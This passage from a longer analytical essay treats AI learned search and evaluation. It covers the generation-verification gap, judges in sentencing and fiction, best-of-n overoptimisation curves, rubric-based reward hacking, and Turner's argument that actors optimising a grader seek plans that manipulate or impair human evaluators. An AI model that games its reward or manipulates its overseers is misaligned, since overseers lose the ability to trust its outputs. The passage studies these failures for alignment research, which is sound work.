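Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, but filling in the grid may take an hour of trial and error. Computer scientists make this contrast precise. Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and in P if it can find a solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P.

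Judging an answer may be easier than producing one in the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. With 20 towns, checking a proposed trip takes 20 look-ups, one for each road. There are about 61 quadrillion possible orders. Some methods avoid trying most of them, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every large map.

These facts are about running time, but training first has to find the evaluator or the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that the evaluator is often also easier to learn. To judge routes through a maze, a network only needs to learn from examples in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is ranked above one that doesn't, whereas to walk the maze it has to learn the best direction in every cell.

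The paper tested a less tidy task, summarising texts. One language model learned to write summaries directly from people's choices between pairs of summaries. A second model, with the same starting point and the same data, learned to score summaries. The first model then wrote 25 summaries of each text, the second ranked them, and the researchers trained the first model further on the best and worst of each batch. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that the summaries had improved again, although the researchers had used no new human choices. Apparently the scoring model had learned something from the data that the writing model had not.

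The proposed explanation is that the standard for a good summary is simpler than the policy for writing one, and that simpler functions take fewer examples to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents this as a hypothesis. The usual theory linking simplicity to the number of examples needed often fails to predict how deep networks behave. The scorer and the writer in these experiments were also nearly identical networks, so there were about as many possible scorers as possible writers.

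A network can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for judges that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training doubles the probability of each correct round trip, from one in a billion to two in a billion, and leaves the incorrect ones almost unchanged. The model now ranks correct trips above incorrect ones, but it still generates any particular correct trip only twice in a billion attempts on average.

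In mathematics, models seem to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard problems step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right when solving the problem. The comparison slightly favours checking, though, because a checker that calls every step wrong scores 70% on a solution in which 30% of the steps are right.

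### Why judgement tasks can be different

A program can check a sudoku without knowing how people solve them. But a good judge of stories needs much of the same knowledge as a good writer, such as what readers have seen before, which jokes have gone stale and how much a reader will have guessed by the third page. If most of the difficulty is in acquiring this shared knowledge, learning to judge stories may take nearly as much training as learning to write them.

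Producing an answer can even be easier than judging one, because the producer can choose an easy case. For example, someone asked to set up a chess position that White can win can give White an extra queen, while someone asked to check whether White can win must be able to assess any position. An internal evaluator has an easier task than a general critic because it only judges candidates from its own generator. But those candidates may be similar, and then the evaluator has to detect small differences.

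Judging an answer is much easier when the judge is given the right one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that when fairly small models checked free-form answers against a reference answer, they agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. There is no reference answer for a new short story, or for a burglary case that no court has tried.

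*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that people use "generation-verification gap" for several advantages that judging can have. Checking an answer can take less computation than finding one, as in the round-trip problem. Picking a name from a list can also be easier than remembering it. Finally, models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. Only this last advantage would help much with fiction, because a network choosing between two of its own endings has no fact to recognise and no quick test to run.

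Older studies found that models were sometimes worse at judging answers than at producing them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models understand less than we would expect of a person who produced equally good work, and tested this partly by asking models to pick the right answer from a set. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gave a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong. The models in both studies are now well out of date, but the results show that a model that is good at producing answers isn't automatically good at judging them.

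*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that answered questions better also judged answers better, and that each model judged more accurately on questions it had answered correctly. The paper describes this as insufficient evidence of a real link. Another possible explanation is that easy questions are easy both to answer and to judge.

### Where an evaluator can come from

When a network learns an evaluator for a single task, the benefit on that task alone has to justify all the resources the evaluator uses. AlphaGo's estimate of a position's value, for example, was useful only for Go. A network trained only to sentence burglars would have to learn from burglary cases alone how much weight to give remorse.

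A language model may be able to reuse an evaluator it has already learned. To predict book reviews, appeal judgments and quarrels between readers, it has to learn a good deal about what people approve of. Training on a new task then only has to teach it to use this general knowledge of human judgement to choose among candidates, which should take much less training than acquiring the knowledge. The network here reuses people's standards, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had in mind the reuse of optimisation machinery.

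The evaluator can also come from the prompt. When a user writes "prefer the version with less explanation", the model applies that criterion. Training then has to supply only the general ability to apply a standard expressed in words, not the criterion itself. But a prompt can contain only what somebody can state, so some criteria are still hard to specify. For example, "choose the fairer sentence" doesn't define fairness, so the model has to get that notion from outside the prompt.

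Borrowing and prompting both spread the evaluator's length over many tasks. In the earlier comparison of program lengths, search was shorter than the direct policy only if the evaluator took fewer than 800 units. A 900-unit evaluator is too long for a single task, but if thirty tasks share it, each task's share is only 30 units, and search is much shorter than the direct policy. The same general knowledge can shorten direct policies too, though, because a model can use what it has learned about readers' preferences while it writes.

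### Adding the evaluator's cost to the diversity model

In Hubinger and colleagues' diversity model, training divides its optimisation power P between tuning the network for N different instances and building a search of x bits, which takes f(x) of that power. The model has no separate term for the evaluator, so the version below adds one. This extension isn't from a published source, and its numbers are invented.

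Let c be the training power that the evaluator costs, in bits, and keep the earlier cost of 10 bits of training for each bit of search. Then f(x) = c + 10x if the network searches at all, and f(0) = 0. Each instance gets

(P − c − 10x)/N + x

bits with search and P/N bits without it. Search gives the higher total when

x(N − 10) > c.

At x = 20, the evaluator breaks even at 200 bits for N = 20 and 1,800 bits for N = 100. Training has only P bits available, so c + 10x can't exceed P. With P = 1,000, as in the original example, the evaluator can take at most 800 bits when x = 20. An evaluator that takes 1,800 bits is possible only if P is at least 2,000.

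With P = 1,000 and x = 20, each instance gets these totals:

| Evaluator's cost c | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 60 | 28 |
| 200 | 50 | 26 |
| 600 | 30 | 22 |
| 800 | 20 | 20 |

Even an evaluator that takes most of the training budget is worth building when there are a hundred different instances. With twenty, search no longer has an advantage when the evaluator takes 200 bits.

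Because the evaluator's c bits are needed only once, however much the network searches, they also favour a lot of search or none. With N = 20 and c = 400, a search of 20 bits gives 40 bits per instance, less than the 50 without search, while a search of 60 bits gives 60. But even 20 bits requires finding the best of about a million candidates, and a network that writes out twenty complete answers and picks one gets only about 4.3 bits. At x = 4.3, the value of c at which search breaks even falls to 43 bits for N = 20 and 387 bits for N = 100. An evaluator with a large c therefore makes sense only for a network that can search far more efficiently than by writing whole answers.

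Sharing an evaluator across tasks, by contrast, favours search. If one evaluator serves k tasks with N instances each, search is worthwhile when x(kN − 10) > c, provided the same search machinery works for all of them. Five tasks with 20 instances each then have the same break-even value of c as one task with 100 instances.

So far, every bit of search has counted in full. With a stand-in evaluator, some of the search goes into features that don't make answers better. If only a fraction r of the search counts towards true quality, the condition becomes

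x(rN − 10) > c.

With x = 20 and N = 100, the break-even cost falls from 1,800 bits to 800 if r is one half, and to 300 if r is one quarter. With N = 20 and r one half, it is zero, so even a free evaluator brings no benefit. (A fixed r is a simplification, since stronger selection tends to magnify a judge's errors.)

However, a low r makes search rare only if the grader detects the evaluator's mistakes. If the grader makes the same mistakes, nearly all of the search raises the training score, and training will produce search as though r were close to 1.

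### A sentencing decision

Suppose the law in an imaginary country allows 12 to 60 months in prison for burglary. The court must start from a whole number of years and take off a third if the burglar pleads guilty. The permitted range contains 49 whole-month terms, but only six are possible after a guilty plea: 16, 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56 months. A few lines of code could check a term against these rules without representing anything about burglary.

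Choosing among the six requires the standard of good sentencing, which takes much longer to describe. Only part of the standard for consistency can be described briefly. It is easy to check that two burglars who played the same role got the same term, but to compare a sentence with those of other courts, someone has to decide which earlier cases were similar.

A court decision can also affect future cases. In Norton and Rapoport's 2025 *ABI Journal* article, Judge Norton of a US bankruptcy court tells Rapoport, a law professor, that she will create a bad precedent if the law and the evidence compel her to. She says that she would then probably announce the decision in court instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that she is bound. Scoring that choice would require considering later cases as well as the parties in front of her.

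With only six candidates, search saves little effort in finding options, and nearly all the work is in applying the long standard. A direct policy could calculate the permitted terms and pick one from experience. Search becomes more useful when the parts of a criminal sentence interact. If someone has committed five offences and each has ten possible terms, there are 100,000 combinations, and a cap on the total rules many of them out. A network could search for combinations that satisfy the cap, with that short legal test rather than justice as its internal objective, and then choose among them without further search.

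The network would need to learn or borrow an evaluator for the long part of the standard. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran an experiment on GPT-4o that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, and the judges had shown the opposite one.

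Prompts didn't change this. Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and also explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The first prompt is a way to get the model to use the judges' standard, and the second states part of that standard. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

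The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner gave a possible reason. Models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which state the formal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model that gets its evaluator from these opinions may learn how judges justify decisions rather than how they reach them. In another of Posner's experiments, models did well on the short part of the standard. They applied the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a case without any mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

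It isn't obvious whose judgement should count as correct. Posner and Saran defend the human judges, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal would say GPT-4o did better. Without an agreed standard, the experiment can't show which side judged well, only that the model's evaluator differed from the judges'.

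Other studies use the average human answer as the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. All the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This test is fairly easy for any system that gives consistent answers. If five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, they miss their average of 8 by a mean of 2.4 years, while a program that always answers "10 years" misses it by 2.

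Still, a prediction of human judgement can be more useful than the judgement itself. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study of pretrial release decisions in which a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. According to the review, this is because judges give too much weight to striking but unreliable details. An evaluator learned from human judgements can leave out some of this noise.

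On legal questions, models' answers also generally track those of lay people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found this by putting 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable to 26 models and to human participants. But the models' answers varied less, leaned more towards governments and companies, and sometimes turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule. Such a rule is the kind of short stand-in that a network might learn. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise found much more disagreement among people than among models. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all have learned the same mistakes from similar texts.

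Language models make some of the same mistakes as people when they judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models on judicial scenarios. A person's prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but the models were more inclined than people to think well of someone for having been a victim.

Studies in which models grade legal work, which is closer to what an internal evaluator would do, have produced conflicting results. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model's grades for appeal judgments with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict, 0.71 for logical reasoning, 0.63 for application of the law and 0.45 for consistency with the facts. The last figure is surprising, since consistency with the facts looks like one of the easier things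 to check, but a correlation can also be low because nearly all the judgments get similar marks. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three experts and several models rate the sentencing factors that another model had picked out in 200 cases, and found reasonable agreement.

However, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of human examiners. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and differed from people's. In the favourable studies, models mostly rated separate, named qualities, so they may grade well when someone has already divided the standard into parts.

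### A short story

Some of the criteria for judging a story are short and local. A program can check a word limit and, given a list of events, whether a character who died on page two speaks on page four. It can also check a poem's metre one line at a time with a pronouncing dictionary, so a poet can try alternatives for each line of a sonnet without comparing whole poems. Rhyme links some lines, but each rhyme involves only a few.

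A test for surprise would have to be long and cover the whole story, because whether an ending surprises depends on every hint before it and on other stories the reader knows. Changing one sentence on the first page can ruin the surprise. A network that searched for consistent clues would still need another evaluator to tell whether the solution is dull.

For *LitBench*, the largest test of such evaluators, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write in response to a prompt and vote for the stories they like. They paired stories on the same prompt whose votes differed by at least 25%, and required the winner to be the later of the two, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer. Because 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, they removed pairs until neither winners nor losers tended to be longer. This left 2,480 pairs for testing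 and 43,827 for training.

The best model without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. Small open models scored between 56% and 60%, and guessing gives 50%. Judges that Fein and colleagues trained on the voting data reached 78%. For one type of trained judge, larger networks did hardly any better than small ones, so what these judges learned about Reddit users' taste seems to fit into about a billion parameters, which is small for a language model but too large to be a compact objective. Training the judge to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

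Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Some losers had grammatical errors or incoherent plots, but these faults didn't generally distinguish losers from winners. This suggests that a search guided only by the short, local tests would miss most of what readers reward.

Selecting with 78% accuracy improves results only modestly. Suppose again that one story in ten is good, and that a network writes two and keeps the one its evaluator prefers. Both are good 1% of the time and exactly one is good 18% of the time, so the network keeps a good story about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt and 19% with a perfect evaluator.

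In a further experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best trained judge ranked them. People who saw the top and bottom story for a prompt chose the top one 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The gap between the top story and a typical one is presumably smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged no better than chance in this experiment, although it had scored 73% on human-written stories, so an evaluator can lose its accuracy when a model writes the candidates.

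Results also vary with the test. In *Beyond Correctness*, 14 general language models judged pairs of creative texts with an average accuracy of 53.9%, and the best reached 68.7% on the English pairs. A model's accuracy also varied widely between genres. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether models could find the individual expressions that human readers had marked as original or as failing in context. Small models trained for this task did worse than large reasoning models, the reverse of what Fein and colleagues found for whole stories.

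Models seem to prefer text that models wrote, which is a particular danger for internal search. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. The model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 and favoured model-written stories. On some aspects it gave every model-written story the same score, and an evaluator that does this can't guide a search through a model's own drafts.

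Newer models show the same tendency when judging academic prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write sections of research papers and then compare model-written sections with the published originals. They preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. If the human versions really were better, the models did worse than guessing. When the researchers tuned the grading criteria on human-written sections, the models scored the human versions higher, including for papers not used in the tuning. So part of the problem was the criteria rather than the models' ability to apply them.

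### Using the judge during training instead

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of judging with producing in fiction. They say a model has a generation-verification gap if, for some N, the story it picks from N of its own is better on average than a single story it writes. They tested two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of its N stories and picked the one that won most often. The picks beat single stories more than half the time even when N was 2, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model.

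The reference judge was another model, GPT-5.2, whose preferences may resemble theirs. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because any judge slightly better than chance will produce a positive gap if the stories vary in quality. It doesn't measure how much training or computation the judge needs. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements for 8 stories and 2,016 for 64, so a network that did this internally could use far more computation on judging than on writing.

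Motwani and colleagues then used the judge for training. A frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model compared new stories in pairs using written criteria, with a new criterion added every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The training used no stronger model and no human ratings, so the original model must have been able to recognise improvements that it wasn't yet making in its own stories.

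But the trained model produces its better stories in one attempt. As in the summarising experiment, the comparisons took place during training, which turned their results into an amortised policy. An evaluator that is easy to learn therefore helps the base optimiser as much as it would help a search inside the network. Developers can also write the search themselves and use a trained model only for the scores, as Fein and colleagues did when they ranked 64 stories. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in search like this may reduce the benefit of a learned optimiser.

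It can still be useful for a network to compare candidates itself when a request combines demands in a way that training can't have prepared it for. Someone might ask for a sonnet whose lines begin with the letters of a friend's name and whose last line repeats the first backwards. The checks are short and the combination is new, so trying out lines would probably help. To make the sonnet good as well, the network may rely on whatever taste training has already built into its writing.

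## How hard can a system search against a learned judge before results get worse?

A network that uses a roughly accurate evaluator to pick the better of two drafts will probably gain a little. If it picks the best of two thousand, it may gain much more, or it may do worse than with a single draft. In tasks such as writing legal rulings or fiction, the amount of search that training would reward depends partly on how much an imperfect evaluator can support.

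### Why the winner is usually overrated

Each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. A candidate can score highest because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or both. Picking the highest scorer therefore favours overrated candidates as well as good ones, even if the evaluator underrates candidates as often as it overrates them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's worth.

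If the errors among the top candidates are ordinary in size, more search still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 20 candidates then scores about 2.6 above average, but half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.3 above average. A perfect evaluator would have picked one about 1.9 above average. Adding more candidates continues to raise both the error and the true quality of the top scorer, on average.

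More search can lower quality if the judge occasionally makes a very large mistake. Suppose one story in ten is good and the judge recognises good stories perfectly, but it ranks any poor story that claims to have won a prize above all the others. One draft in a thousand makes that claim. A network that writes one draft produces a good story 10% of the time. If it writes 20 drafts and the judge picks one, it succeeds 86% of the time, and with 44 drafts it reaches its peak of about 95%. With 1,000 drafts the success rate drops to 37%, because there is a 63% chance that at least one draft claims a prize. With 5,000 it is below 1%.

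### The curve for best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection means generating n answers and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how large n can get before results get worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. A language model then wrote many answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked one, and the gold model scored it.

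The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation, and for best-of-n they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain in gold score over a single answer. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model would write without it. The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly the judge's mistakes eat into it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the gains are:

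| Candidates n | d | Gain in true quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Twenty candidates bring 92% of the largest possible gain. Past the peak, results decline slowly because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. A designer who searches several times too many candidates therefore loses little, but a system that can search millions could lose the whole gain.

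Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They suggest that ordinary noise in the judge, as in the bell-curve example, lowers α. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

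Larger judges had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked at a higher divergence. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to start with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, though, so searching with a better model doesn't seem to make results worse any sooner.

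These models were from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curve may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a judge. Their experiments also don't account for any difference between the gold model and what people want.

In an updated version of the experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and studied how the safe amount of search depends on the judge's training data. For a simplified model they prove that

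gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in true quality, K the divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more search cannot raise this limit, and it may do harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with ln(pM), which for best-of-n means that the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the relevant data. The gain itself grows far more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(ln M) by a factor of only 1.4.

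Their measurements fitted this square-root law well, though for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer can't be inferred from the quality of any other, so M comparisons can inform the judge about at most 2M answers. Such a standard is about as far from a compact objective as possible. If a short rule determined quality, a judge could learn it from a limited number of comparisons and apply it to every new answer, so the limit would not apply. Real standards for stories or rulings presumably lie between these extremes. The judges in the experiments generalised to prompts they had never seen, yet their gains still followed the curve.

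### Judges and rubrics where nobody can check the answer

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If a judge gives worse outputs higher scores from the start, it is best not to search at all.

They also tested a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. In one experiment, they introduced errors only into the top 5% of a judge's scores. With a well-chosen λ and around 50 or more candidates, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n. But developers need some measurements of true quality to choose λ or n in advance. When nobody can write down the standard for a task, these measurements are expensive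 because people have to supply them.

Another approach, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, on the premise that judges fail on answers unlike those they were trained on. In the paper's experiments, results from plain best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, as usual, while results with the corrected scores kept improving. The peak therefore depends on both the judge and the selection rule, and a better rule can move it.

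Rubrics are a popular way to train models on questions that have no checkable answer. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model marks which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. The base optimiser searches against the judge by adjusting the model towards answers the judge scores highly. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but were not used in training.

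Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

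The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, they credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that touched on the right topic without making the required claim. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changes the trained model even if the rubric stays the same. It uses a common remedy, training on the scores of several judges together, but this can cancel only the mistakes that the judges don't share.

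Training against a judge can make answers worse even when the judge applies its rubric correctly. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

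Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how people and models write rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding an answer for containing something, and under 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. This describes well what goes wrong when someone writes a short criterion for a standard that has no short description. However, the evidence is correlational, and the checkers are also models that may have blind spots.

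*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that optimising an imperfect reward can make results worse in models that answer questions about images. In some runs, quality fell steadily while the reward rose. In a milder case, where the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

### Turner's argument against graders

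In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that developers shouldn't build systems that aim at high evaluations in the first place. He had in mind designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. ("Grader" here means any evaluator of plans, including one inside the system, rather than the process that assigns training scores.)

Suppose developers want a system to make diamonds, and their grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and humans can be confused or manipulated, so one of those plans would probably impair the group enough to make them stop early and write down an enormous number. An actor that wants only a high evaluation will prefer that plan to any plan that makes diamonds. The developers would have to make the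 grader robust against every plan the actor could find, which Turner thought hopeless.

Turner's alternative was a system that values diamonds themselves. He contrasted a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about finding plans his mother would rate highly. Both children may plan and evaluate their plans, but only the second has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluation. Turner added that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that a reflective agent would avoid lines of thought likely to fool its own judgement.

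Shah replied that the alternative has a similar problem. If the developers mistakenly reward the system for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. Turner answered that a system with diamond values wants to avoid errors, while one that optimises a grader seeks them out. Shah was not convinced, and imagined a diamond-making system that looks for more efficient processes and keeps finding ones that leave a few more impurities. That search would push it toward the limits of its own concept of a diamond. He also held that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't exploit its errors.

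The best-of-n curve partly supports Turner's remark about three plans. With the same illustrative constants, three candidates give d = 0.66 and a gain of 0.55, well short of the peak. But Shah pointed out that considering few plans does not by itself make a system safe, because how the system generated them also matters. If training has already shaped the generator to score well with the same evaluator, most of the selection has happened before the three plans appear. Gao and colleagues also found over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, where a trained model could be past the peak even if it wrote only one answer.

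Another commenter said that real planners would choose by something like the softer rule that Khalaf and colleagues later tested, and so wouldn't always take the top-scoring option. A critic replied that this makes little difference when one option scores far above the rest. At λ = 1, an option with a 10-point lead is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as its rival.

Turner's argument only partly applies to a learned optimiser. Under the strict definition, such a system selects by an internal score, but that doesn't mean it aims for a high score in Turner's sense. It might only use the score to choose among a few sensible plans. The danger he describes grows as the generator that proposes the plans gets better at finding whatever scores well.

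### When the judge is inside the network

In the best-of-n experiments, the judge is a separate model and the researchers decide how many candidates it compares, so the search does not stop automatically when quality starts to fall. In a learned internal search, by contrast, training would adjust the generator, the evaluator and the amount of search together.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, so the effect doesn't require a separate reward model. This is a little closer to the case of internal optimisation, but the selection still took place during training, and the experiments did not test whether the finished model compared candidates.

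Suppose a network does compare drafts internally. If comparing a few more would raise its training score, training will tend to increase the search. If the extra drafts are mostly ones the evaluator overrates, and the training score falls as a result, training will tend to reduce the search or correct the evaluator. It might even lead the network to mark down unfamiliar drafts, much as *From Curiosity to Caution* does by design. On the training data, therefore, the amount of search should settle near the point where more search would no longer raise the training score. This is an argument about what training favours, not a measurement, and gradient descent could fail to reach that point. For example, if quality first falls and then rises with more search, training might eliminate the search before reaching the rise.

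The stopping point also limits the amount of search that training would reward. In the diversity model, a fixed share r of the search counted towards true quality, but on the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the average return per unit of d is 1 − 0.25d, which falls as the search gets stronger. An imperfect evaluator can therefore make a modest search worthwhile even where it could never make a strong one worthwhile. For tasks without a compact objective, this weakens both the claim that search won't appear at all and the expectation that it will be powerful.

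Training finds the point where more search stops raising the training score. If the internal evaluator shares the mistakes of whatever assigns that score, that point may come after results have started to get worse, or never come at all. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar with their weak judge, whose scores were still at or near their highest at the end of training, although the stronger checkers' scores had peaked midway.

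A new kind of task can also move the peak. Suppose training has taught a network to compare about 150 drafts, the best number for β = 0.25. On unfamiliar requests its evaluator makes larger mistakes, and β rises to 0.5. The peak is then at d = 1, or about six drafts. At 150 drafts the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0, so the network does no better than with one draft, and with any higher β it does worse. The network can't easily detect this, because its evaluator still gives high scores. Finding the new peak takes samples of true quality, as in Khalaf and colleagues' method, and the finished network receives none.

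Extra computation at run time can cause the same problem on familiar tasks. A network may have learned to compare drafts until its time runs out. If training allowed time for 150 drafts and a developer later allows 150,000, the gain on the illustrative curve drops from 1.00 to 0.57. A network that learned to stop once a draft scores above some threshold is safer on ordinary requests, since it won't use the extra time. But if it finds no good draft that scores above the threshold on a hard request, it will keep searching, and more time makes it more likely to find a draft that scores well without being good. A program that searches for checkmate can safely use any amount of extra time, because the rule for checkmate is correct for every position.

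## What has been found inside trained networks

If a long criterion discourages internal search, researchers should find search inside networks trained on tasks with short criteria and little of it in networks that write fiction. The clearest evidence so far comes from two games, Sokoban and chess, in which one sentence defines success. The evidence from language models is more limited and mostly concerns rhyme, one of the few parts of a poem that a short program can check.

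Most of these studies use probes and interventions. A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and a probe is a simple program trained to predict some fact, such as the agent's next move, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might really be detecting how many pieces are left on the board. It adds that a failed probe proves little, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

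### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. A level is solved when every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on this game by reward alone, without giving them the rules or a planning procedure. Their most reliable design had three layers and ran through them three times before each move, so each pass could build on earlier results. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 57% for ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a built-in tree of predicted states.

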